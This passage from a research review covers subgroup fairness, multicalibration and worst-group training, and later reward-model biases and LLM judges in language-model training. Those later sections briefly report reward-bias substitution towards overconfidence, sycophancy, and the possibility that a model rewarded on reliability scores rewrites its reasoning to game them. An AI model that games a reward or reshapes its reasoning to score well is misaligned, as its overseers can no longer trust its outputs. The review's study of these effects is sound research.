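The comparison also favours the subgroup method in one respect, because that method trains against the same Auditor that later measures the result. A classifier could learn to pass the Auditor's checks while mistreating subgroups that the Auditor tends to miss. To look for such subgroups, Kearns and colleagues ran a brute-force audit on Communities and Crime with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents. With two attributes, a subgroup depends on two weights, and they checked 400 combinations of weights in each round.

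Before any correction, the worst of these 400 subgroups had a gamma-unfairness of 0.028, and 61% of them exceeded 0.02. The classifier wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly Black ones. By round 7 the bias had reversed, and by round 13 it had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 no subgroup exceeded 0.0028. The improvement for these subgroups was therefore not an artefact of a weak Auditor.

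Many of the 400 weight combinations were duplicates, because the cut-off was fixed at zero and doubling both weights selects the same communities. The check was therefore coarser than a test of 400 different subgroups. It is also little evidence of how well the Auditor searches over 18 attributes. With all 18, the Auditor had estimated the accuracy-only classifier's unfairness at 0.026, but a search using only two attributes found a subgroup at 0.028. If both runs started from the same classifier, the Auditor had missed a slightly worse subgroup. The exact solver in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* later revealed the same weakness.

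### Calibration on 10 to 20 groups

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) asked how often a model needs correction after training to be calibrated on many groups. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset they chose between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as seniors, Black women, or married people over 60, and left out any group with less than about 0.5% of the data. They trained a model normally, then corrected its scores with either Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm or a newer family of algorithms.

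Their main measure was the average gap between a group's scores and its actual outcome rates, smoothed across neighbouring scores. They reported this gap for the worst group, without weighting it by group size. They also tried a simpler alternative, isotonic regression, which ignores groups and adjusts all scores with a single rising curve.

The corrections gave simple neural networks no statistically significant improvement on most tabular datasets. For models that were already well calibrated overall, including logistic regression and random forests, the worst group's error fell by at most 0.01 on the bank marketing, credit default and census income data, but by 0.03 to 0.07 on a dataset of US mortgage applications. Hansen and colleagues repeated the tabular experiments with a second set of groups and reached similar conclusions.

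The table gives the worst group's error on MEPS, a survey of medical spending with about 11,000 records.

| Model | No correction | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the algorithms can help models that start out badly calibrated, such as support vector machines and naive Bayes. But after correction, every row has the same figure and the same accuracy, 83.5%. Only about 17% of the people in this dataset have the outcome, so always answering no would be right about 83% of the time. The researchers tried holding back between 5% and 100% of the training data for the correction. The most likely explanation is that the chosen setting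 held back all of it, leaving nothing to train the original model on. In that case the algorithm replaced naive Bayes with a much cruder model instead of repairing it.

In the first row, an error of 0.086 means that the network's scores for the worst group were off by almost nine percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 points for the whole population. So although correction did not help, this result does not show that every group was well served. The algorithms may have had too little data to do better, and part of the measured error may be noise, since a group that makes up 0.5% of this dataset has about 55 members.

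Larger models gained more from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm, which reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six experiments on text and images. For a vision model that looks for cancer in images of lymph node tissue, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a language model that flags toxic comments, it fell from 0.06 to 0.043. Isotonic regression, which doesn't use the groups, reduced the language model's error to 0.032, so much of its miscalibration was evidently common to everyone.

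Holding back data for the correction leaves less for training the model. With a neural network on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues held back 40% of the data, while accuracy was highest when they held back 10%. Holding back 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Using the same data for training and correction sometimes worked, but on the credit data it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. The best settings for the correction also varied by dataset and model, and many settings gave no improvement.

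### Why the two sets of results differ

Kearns and colleagues found that fairness to subgroups required a special method and some loss of accuracy, while Hansen and colleagues found that a special method added little for many models. The most likely reason for the difference is that the first group tested for equal false positive rates and the second tested for calibration. Training a model for accuracy also tends to make it calibrated, as Błasiok and colleagues proved for idealized neural networks, but nothing comparable pushes an accurate classifier towards equal false positive rates.

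A constructed example shows how one model can produce both results. In group A, 60 of 100 people score 0.7 and 40 score 0.2. In group B, 20 of 100 people score 0.7 and 80 score 0.2. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the classifier accepts everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get a yes | 60 | 20 |
| False positives | 18 | 6 |
| True negatives in the group | 50 | 70 |
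| False positive rate | 36% | 9% |

An auditor would find the scores well calibrated but would also find a 27-point gap in false positive rates between A and B. Correcting the scores to close this gap would make them less accurate, unless someone collects more information about each person. If A and B are intersectional subgroups, fairness constraints applied to each attribute separately can leave much of the gap in place.

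The studies also chose groups differently. Kearns and colleagues searched a huge class for the worst subgroup, whereas Hansen and colleagues checked at most 20 groups they had picked beforehand. Searching will find larger violations than checking a short list, both because it covers real problems that the list omits and because it selects subgroups that fared badly by chance. The models also differed, but this probably matters less. Kearns and colleagues used only linear classifiers, but Hansen and colleagues also tested a linear model, logistic regression, and it gained little from correction on most of their tabular datasets.

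This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither team tested it. A direct test would train linear models and neural networks on the same datasets, then measure false positive rates and calibration on new data, first for a short list of groups and then with a search over a large class of groups. If the rule is what matters, better models should be better calibrated on subgroups but still have gaps in their false positive rates. If the list of groups is what matters, calibration should look good on the short list and much worse under the search.

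### Calibration on unlisted groups

*MCGrad* (2025), a later paper from researchers at Meta, carries out part of this test by keeping the calibration rule and changing the groups. It starts from logistic regression on 11 datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million records each. It measures the worst group's error over Hansen and colleagues' lists, which contain fewer than 15 groups per dataset, and again over a large collection of groups that were generated from combinations of features and never specified by the user.

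| Method | Average reduction in error, listed groups | Average reduction in error, unlisted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 36% | 1.4% |
| Tree method with listed groups | 51% | 11.9% |
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |

The two middle methods received the list of groups and improved calibration mainly for those groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm increased the error on unlisted groups in four of the 11 datasets. This is the calibration counterpart of fairness gerrymandering, and running a correction method on a short list was enough to cause it.

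MCGrad itself receives no list of groups. It trains many small decision trees on all the features together with the model's current score, adds their corrections to the score, and repeats the process. The trees can find groups that nobody named, and protecting those groups did not make results worse for the listed ones. The error on unlisted groups fell by 93% on the employment data, which has 3.2 million records, but by only 4% on the credit data, which has 30,000, and by 3% on MEPS. A shortage of data may therefore explain part of Hansen and colleagues' finding that correction rarely helps on tabular data. MCGrad's developers ran this comparison themselves, after tuning the default settings on 35 of the company's internal datasets, so independent tests might find a smaller advantage.

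Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) introduced the tree method in the table in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*. They tested it on six tasks, three of which used US census data with around 50 groups each, and concluded that ordinary training is often not enough. For predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, their correction reduced the worst group's error from 0.282 after ordinary training to 0.087. However, the starting model for census data was a simple linear one, and correcting only each group's average score, a far weaker requirement than multicalibration, reduced the error to 0.094. For predicting travel time to work, the uncorrected model's multicalibration error was already low, and Jin and colleagues accept that this partly agrees with Hansen and colleagues.

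### Very small groups

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) tested neural networks on many more small groups. It used census data to build 80 tasks, predicting employment or income in each of the ten most populous US states in four different years. The groups were disabled people, racial groups, and the disabled members of each racial group. A task had up to 81 groups, up to 55 of which each made up at most 0.25% of the population.

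For each task, they measured the largest gap between scores and outcomes in any group within any of about ten score intervals, then averaged these gaps over the 40 tasks of each kind.

| Groups | Task | Ordinary training | After multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | Employment | 0.674 | 0.559 |
| All groups | Income | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| Disabled people only | Employment | 0.121 | 0.161 |
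| Disabled people only | Income | 0.109 | 0.147 |

The correction helped when there were many small groups, and it lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, by at most about half a percentage point. It did harm when there was one large group. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the network was already fairly well calibrated for disabled people, a large and varied group, so a fixed adjustment made things worse.

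Chance must account for a good part of the high figures for all groups. The smallest group in a task had about 30 members on average, and Halevy and colleagues included any group with at least one disabled member in each of the training, validation and test sets. If a test interval contains only one person, with a score of 0.5, the gap is 0.5 whatever that person's outcome, even if the score is exactly right. Taking the maximum over dozens of groups and ten intervals then selects such cases. The comparison between methods is more informative than the size of the gaps, because the same noise affected all methods.

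The same experiments include Fair Mixup, a training method designed around one listed group. It trains a network on artificial people, each a blend of a minority member and a majority member, and penalizes unequal treatment. In the employment task with disabled people as the only group, the version that targets statistical parity reduced the largest gap slightly, from 0.121 to 0.117. When Halevy and colleagues extended it to all the groups at once, the largest gap rose from 0.674 to 0.715. Blending random pairs of people, without balancing the groups or adding a penalty, reduced the gap to 0.628. Halevy and colleagues suspect that balancing caused the increase, because drawing equal numbers from a tiny group and from everyone else leaves less training data.

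O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, checked every subgroup that a combination of recorded features can describe. For each one, they calculated how many yes predictions would be compatible with the recorded outcomes. After they dropped subgroups for which any number was compatible, between about 6,000 and 56,000 remained per dataset. The table gives the share of these in which a model's number of yes predictions fell outside the compatible range.

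| Dataset | Subgroups checked | Decision tree | Neural network | Logistic regression with a multicalibration step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 53,357 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| COMPAS | 6,247 | 14.4% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Bank Marketing | 56,169 | 5.8% | 1.7% | 43.5% |

The compatible ranges were very wide, so these are large discrepancies. One subgroup in Adult consisted of 103 non-white married women with office jobs and similar ages, working hours and education. Of these women, 34 had high incomes, and anywhere from 2 to 67 predictions of high income would have passed. The tree and the network predicted none, and the multicalibrated model predicted 73. About 80% of the records checked came from the models' own training data, so unfamiliar cases can't be the main reason for the failures.

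It is less clear whether they are failures of fairness. If each of the 103 women had about a one-in-three chance of a high income, the most accurate yes-or-no answer for each of them would be no. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from turning probabilities into decisions, which would cause inconsistency even with perfect scores. The 43.5% on Bank Marketing probably has a similar cause. O'Neill and Costello attribute it to the method's aggressive corrections, but they also counted a score as a yes whenever it exceeded the dataset's overall rate of about 12%. This rule predicts a yes for far more customers than actually said yes.

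Their own classifier passes every check by construction, but only because it gives no answer when neither a uniform yes nor a uniform no fits a set of people with identical records. In Adult, it gives no answer for half of the people. They also show that non-white people in Adult are more exposed to noisy estimates, because 37% of them belong to sets of 25 or fewer people with identical records, compared with 9% of white people.

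### Training for parity across intersections

Since 2018, experiments on parity rules have agreed with Kearns and colleagues' main result. Lee and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS data with a penalty for unequal predictions between white and non-white defendants. The gap between those two groups shrank, but gaps remained between men and women, because the penalty did not include gender, and among non-white ethnic groups, because it treated them as a single group. A joint penalty on gender and detailed ethnicity brought average predictions close together across all combinations of the two, but somewhat reduced accuracy.

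Kim and colleagues report that their method beat earlier ones by the widest margin when there were many attributes and therefore many tiny subgroups. But the smallest subgroups did not reliably benefit, so a parity method can improve the overall trade-off between accuracy and subgroup fairness without helping people in the groups with the least data.

### Familiar data and hypothetical decisions

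Most of these experiments draw on the same few sources. O'Neill and Costello use Adult, released in 1996, and COMPAS. Kearns and colleagues also use Adult, and Lee and colleagues also use COMPAS. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), which compares measures of calibration error, uses the 2019 census survey and data from a 1998 competition. Seven of the 11 datasets in *MCGrad* come from the census survey, and the other four have fewer than 115,000 records each. Agreement between studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each used different data, because the same quirks in the data may influence several experiments.

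The experimenters also chose nearly all the groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes using a fixed collection of interpretable groups as common practice. Such a collection is easy to report and ensures that each group has enough members, but an experiment that corrects and evaluates a model on the same groups can't detect harm to other groups. The results for unlisted groups in *MCGrad* suggest that leaving them out can hide most of the remaining error.

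Finally, the experiments can show that ordinary training produces these patterns on real records, but not how often deployed systems do so or how much harm results. Researchers use tasks such as predicting from a census form whether someone earns more than $50,000 because the datasets are large and public and include many protected attributes. Nobody makes decisions about people this way, so a false positive doesn't deny anyone a loan or their freedom. The recorded outcomes are also at least close to the truth. In lending or policing, they may reflect past decisions, and people may change their behavior in response to the decision rule.

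## Experiments on other objectives defined over chosen groups

Developers also divide data into groups for reasons other than fairness. A model that identifies birds may be accurate on average but fail on waterbirds photographed over land. A developer who knows this can list those photographs as a group and train the model to do better on them. This kind of objective measures only the average within each listed group, so, like a fairness rule defined over chosen groups, it doesn't separately measure performance on unlisted groups. In experiments, such objectives have often done nothing for an unlisted group and have sometimes left it worse off than ordinary training would have.

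### The worst-group objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. The worst-group objective instead minimizes

max over g in G of (average loss in group g),

where G is the set of listed groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this objective to large neural networks that tend to learn misleading cues. For a dataset called Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the bird. They then listed four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The smallest, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs.

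The table gives accuracy on new data for the worst listed group.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary training | Worst-group objective, standard settings | Worst-group objective, training stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour of celebrities | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

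With standard settings, the objective made almost no difference on two of the three datasets, because a large network can fit every training example perfectly, which already gives its worst group the lowest possible loss. Stopping training early prevents a perfect fit, so training has to trade errors in one group against errors in another, and the objective then affects the outcome. Average accuracy was one to four points lower than with ordinary training. All these gains are for groups that the researchers had listed because they already knew about the misleading cue.

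### Neglect and displacement

Suppose that 90% of listed group A are easy cases, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% are hard cases, with an error rate of 60%. A's overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. If group B's rate is also 10.5%, the two groups count as equally well served, although the model gets most of A's hard cases wrong. Lowering the error rate on the easy cases by one point improves A's average as much as lowering it on the hard cases by nine points, so the objective doesn't particularly favor improvement on the hard cases. This is neglect, because the objective does little to reduce the 60% error rate but didn't cause it.

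Now suppose that ordinary training gives A an error rate of 10.5% and B a rate of 14%. A model with a rate of 12% in both groups ranks higher under the worst-group objective, because the higher rate falls from 14% to 12%. If A's easy cases stay at 5%, the error rate on its hard cases must have risen from 60% to 75%. This is displacement, because the objective has reduced B's errors in exchange for more errors on cases that nobody listed.

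A high error rate in an unlisted group could be caused by the group objective, or it could have occurred without it. To find out which, a researcher has to train the same model with and without the objective and compare the unlisted group's error rates.

Theory shows that displacement is possible but not how common it is. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any population divided into two or more groups has at least one group for which the following holds. If a developer omits that group, either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal for them has a higher error on the omitted group than ordinary training gives. They point out that this does not mean every omitted group suffers. Even when a harmful optimal model exists, training may find a different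 one that does no harm.

### Hidden subgroups within a diagnosis

A single diagnosis can include both cases that a model classifies accurately and cases that it often gets wrong. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification, tries three ways of finding it, and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

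One way to measure a model's performance on subtypes is schema completion, in which an expert lists the subtypes beforehand and labels the test images accordingly. In one test, a model detected 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure reflects about four misses. Another model classified X-rays of limbs and joints as normal or abnormal. The probability that it scored a random abnormal image above a random normal one was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The low figure for joint disease was partly due to the training labels, because only 60% of the images with that disease were labelled "abnormal". Schema completion can't reveal a subtype that the expert didn't think of.

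In error auditing, someone looks through a model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist did this for a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the missed cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, although about 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set did. On the same measure, the model scored 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

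In algorithmic measurement, a program sorts images into clusters by the model's internal features, and a person then inspects the clusters with unusual error rates. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error cluster. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where hardware appeared in 26% of the images in the low-error cluster and 29% of those in the high-error cluster.

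Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared subgroups under one trained model. Their results are evidence of neglect because they show that the average hid a failure, but they don't show that the choice of disease labels made the failure worse.

Seven years later, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu reported more failures of this kind in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). They clustered X-rays by the balance of fine detail and broad shapes in each image. They trained a model for each of three lung conditions on about 39,000 images from one source, then tested it on images from four sources. Performance varied more between their clusters than between random clusters with the same sizes and shares of diseased patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation, so an audit by age and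 sex could miss these failures.

The test pooled images from all four sources, so the clusters may partly have separated one source from another. Halimi and colleagues also found variation within individual sources, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. But some of their most extreme results are harder to interpret because they come from a category that combines all clusters of fewer than ten images.

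### Rebuilding the missing groups

If the listed groups are too coarse, the worst-group objective may be unable to remove a misleading cue. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) explains that the objective can only change the weight of whole groups. Suppose a cue points to the right answer in 80% of one listed group and 90% of another. Whatever weights training gives the two groups, the cue is right at least 80% of the time, so a model still benefits from using it. The objective can't give more weight to just the cases where the cue is wrong, because they aren't listed as a separate group.

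One remedy is to try to find the missing groups in the data. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced George, a method that clusters examples by a model's internal features and then applies the worst-group objective to the clusters. For each subclass on which the model did badly, George found a cluster that contained a large share of that subclass's examples, though often mixed with many others. Accuracy on the worst subclass still rose substantially. Rough clusters may have been good enough because a cluster with an unusually high share of hard cases gives those cases extra weight even if it also contains easy ones.

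Halimi and colleagues point out that training teaches a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as differences in how a hospital processes its images. If that variation causes failures, clusters based on the network's features may not reveal them.

Sometimes developers know which attributes matter but lack records of them. CAPRA, a method proposed in *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), predicts attributes such as age, sex and image quality from the image itself. It corrects these predictions using a small set of patients whose attributes are on record, then passes the results to an existing training method. Li, Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five such methods on retinal images, skin lesion images and chest X-rays. Accuracy for the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and image type, and fell by 3.2 points in the other,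 on chest X-rays. The best combination for retinal images raised it from 66.9% to 79.0%. Balanced accuracy fell in four combinations, once by 8.5 points.

Some of the largest gains came where the original method had done very badly. On skin lesions, for example, the worst-group objective had a balanced accuracy of 34% when it used rough guesses at the groups. CAPRA also needs someone to choose the attributes, so it helps when records are missing but not when nobody has thought of the relevant attribute.

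### How suppressing one cue increases reliance on another

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces UrbanCars, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture has two misleading cues: the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, each cue independently matches the type of car 95% of the time, so both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

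The researchers then trained networks with the worst-group objective, defining groups by the type of car combined with the background, the object or both. The table, calculated from their results, gives accuracy on test pictures with unusual cues.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Background listed | Object listed | Both listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual background only | 83.2% | 91.8% | 64.3% | 80.7% |
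| Unusual object only | 86.5% | 69.1% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Both unusual | 29.3% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 75.2% |

Listing the background raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds by nearly nine points but lowered it on unusual objects by 17 points. Listing the object had the opposite effect. Accuracy on the unlisted group was lower than under ordinary training, so neglect alone cannot explain the drop.

The design of the dataset suggests why. Suppose the developer lists four groups, one for each combination of background and car. A rule that uses only the background misclassifies every picture in two of them. A rule that uses only the object has an error rate of 5% in all four, because the object matches the car in 95% of the pictures whatever the background. The worst-group objective therefore strongly favours the object rule, even though it misclassifies every picture whose object doesn't match the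 car. Fairness gerrymandering can arise in the same way.

Not every unlisted group did worse. When the researchers listed only one cue, accuracy on pictures with two unusual cues rose by about ten points, presumably because the model relied less on one of the two misleading cues. When they listed both cues, accuracy on these pictures rose to 75.2%. Accuracy on pictures with only an unusual background was then about two points lower than with ordinary training, but this was a trade-off between groups that the objective measured.

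Three other methods that use group labels also reduced errors from the listed cue but increased errors from the other. EIIL, which guesses the groups from a partly trained network, also corrected for one cue and made errors from the other more common. After one pass through the data, the network's answers agreed with the background 83% of the time and with the object 61% of the time. EIIL therefore corrected mainly for the background, and accuracy on images with unusual objects fell to 70.8%. After a second pass, the two cues influenced the network about equally. When EIIL guessed the groups at that point, it corrected for the object instead, and accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds fell to 74.0%.

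The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many models use a watermark to recognize cardboard boxes, because many pictures of boxes in ImageNet, a standard training collection, have one. Adding a watermark to every test picture reduced one widely used network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures, a common way to reduce reliance on texture, slightly increased reliance on the watermark, which then lowered overall accuracy by 25.9 points instead of 25.4.

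The researchers' own remedy trains a separate final layer for each cue, using pictures in which that cue has been altered. It then combines the layers according to which alteration a new picture seems to resemble. On UrbanCars, accuracy on pictures with two unusual cues was within six points of accuracy on the usual mix. The remedy needs no labels for individual pictures, but the developer must know which cues to alter.

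### When unlisted groups benefit

In several experiments, Gourabathina and colleagues found that training a model with a single listed attribute helped groups outside the list. They measured accuracy for the worst-performing group, counting unlisted groups as well as listed ones. Their datasets included CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and CivilComments, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or not.

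| Dataset | Listed attribute | Worst of all groups, ordinary training | Worst of all groups, worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Race | 41.7% | 69.6% |
| CheXpert | Gender | 41.7% | 70.0% |
| CivilComments | Black identity | 48.0% | 66.7% |
| CivilComments | LGBTQ identity | 48.0% | 62.9% |
| CivilComments | Muslim identity | 48.0% | 63.3% |

A likely reason is that the listed and unlisted groups shared a problem. On CheXpert, giving each diagnosis equal weight when retraining the final layer raised the worst group's accuracy to about 71%, slightly more than the worst-group objective did. If the model was failing on a rare diagnosis in every group, fixing this for the listed groups would help the others too. In UrbanCars, by contrast, the easiest way to help the listed groups is to rely more on a cue, and doing so harms an unlisted group.

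The figures also don't rule out that errors shifted to groups that had been doing well. When the worst group's accuracy rises to 70%, every group is at 70% or above, but a group that used to be at 95% may have fallen a long way. Average accuracy on CheXpert fell from 88.6% to about 81%. Before-and-after results for each unlisted group would show which ones lost accuracy.

Some of the study's worst results with an incomplete list of groups probably have another cause. On GRACE, a registry of heart patients, a method called Balanced Softmax had 89% accuracy in its worst group with no group information, but only 42% when the researchers used age groups to choose its settings. Its average accuracy also fell, from 91.5% to 69.5%. Such a broad decline looks more like failed training than harm concentrated on a few omitted groups.

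Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, needs no list of groups during training. It gives more weight to examples on which the first model did badly and corrects the model only in the directions where those errors concentrate. In six of nine settings with one known attribute, it had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods they tested. They still used that attribute to tune MARLA, and the method can miss a group if the groups' errors have little in common.

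### Training language models by category

Developers of language models have also adopted worst-group objectives. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts mathematics problems into groups and concentrates training on the difficult ones. The success rate in the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. An earlier form of the objective reached 37.7%, but it concentrated its weights on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 in the new version.

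*STaR-DRO* (2026) reports lower losses in nearly every listed group, not just in the worst one. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the average loss per group was 34.4% lower than with the standard worst-group objective. This is good evidence that the gains did not come from moving errors between listed groups. Neither result shows what happened to categories outside the list.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studied features of answers instead of groups of people or cases, and measured a feature that the training objective did not include. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate them. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so a developer may subtract a penalty for length from the score. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model four times with no penalty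 and four times at each of two penalty levels.

With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of text), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy the same, so the penalty caused both changes.

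Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more confident. This fits the results, but shorter answers may also be less accurate because they leave less room to work out the facts. The experiment shows that the penalty did harm beyond its effect on length, but it is weaker evidence that a search for a new source of reward caused that harm.

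They also found that a correction can look successful on average but fail within each question. One published method adjusts rewards to remove their correlation with length. Across all answers to a set of questions, it reduced the average strength of that correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But when the researchers compared answers to the same question, four of the five corrected reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three this bias was stronger than the original length bias. The overall correlation was small because opposite patterns between and within questions cancelled out, as opposite acceptance rates do in the original example of fairness gerrymandering.

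Checking the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers cannot in general reveal displacement. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases for which every such check gives the same results, even if the evaluator knows each answer's true quality. After training, however, one case is a clean success, one is a success that also shifts another feature, one shifts the bias without improving quality, and one lowers quality without shifting the bias. The cases differ only in the starting model, which affects the answers the trained model gives. An evaluator therefore has to examine answers from models trained with and without the correction.

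None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough to establish a clean success. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. These would also be a chosen list, and researchers keep finding new biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026), for example, finds that reward models respond to an answer's position and to how closely its style resembles that of particular language models.

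### Judges and predictors of errors

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers. These judges may be biased towards the answer they see first, the longer answer or an answer from their own model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as poor calibration on a group. For example, suppose that when a judge favours the longer answer, it is 80% confident that people will prefer that answer too, but they do so only 60% of the time. The judge is then overconfident on that group of cases.

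The correction, CallM, uses the tree-based method from *MCGrad*. Its inputs are the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. They don't include a list of biases, so measuring its errors by position, length and model family directly tests it on unlisted groups. On five collections of human preferences, CallM reduced the typical calibration error for the worst group by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Existing corrections reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. CallM also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

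Listing the biases helped further, reducing the remaining error for length by another 32% on average. A theorem in the paper explains the difference. Apart from any bias the correction itself fails to remove, bias can remain in an unlisted group if the summary of the answers misses something about both the group's membership and the judge's errors. The correction can therefore work even if the group's members can't be identified from the summary, as long as the summary captures the pattern of errors. Listing the group makes its membership known, which removes this source of bias.

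However, position, length and model family are well-known biases, and a summary of the answers may capture them unusually well. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups. As with any multicalibrated score, it also assumes that the recorded outcomes, here human preferences, are correct.

A similar problem affects scores that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. A developer can use such a score to attach a warning to answers that may be false. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) shows that calibrating the score by topic can hide large errors within a topic. Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were correct. The table divides these answers by the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

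| Written reasoning | Average score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The percentages imply only 87 answers, 34 of them in the first row, so the exact gap is uncertain. But the pattern recurred. Fedorova and colleagues had another language model label each piece of reasoning, for example by whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and added these labels to the list of groups. On four sets of questions, this reduced the average squared error on new answers by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone, while calibration by topic stayed about as good.

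On three of the four sets, the reasoning labels alone gave a lower error than topics did. Topics worked better on the fourth, PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The most useful groups for improving a score may therefore differ from the groups a developer has a duty to protect. For example, a developer may need reliable scores on medical questions even if the score's errors on them are not unusually large.

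These results show neglect, because Fedorova and colleagues do not report that calibrating by topic increased the errors within a topic. They also tested the method on unsafe answers, and they suggest using it to detect reward hacking (specification gaming of a training reward) but have not tested this. They do not use the scores to train the language model, so the model is not rewarded for changing its written reasoning to get a better score. A developer who used the scores as a reward would lose that protection.

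## Audits and measurements of deployed systems

The best-known audits of commercial systems have found large disparities between subgroups, but not fairness gerrymandering in the strict sense, where results are equal across the listed groups but not across their subgroups. To demonstrate gerrymandering, an auditor needs both a system that had to meet a fairness rule for the listed groups and measurements of the subgroups within them, and published audits usually have only one of these.

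### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by gender and skin type, and reported errors for the four combinations. Raji and Buolamwini retested the same companies' programs on the same portraits in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

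| Company | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

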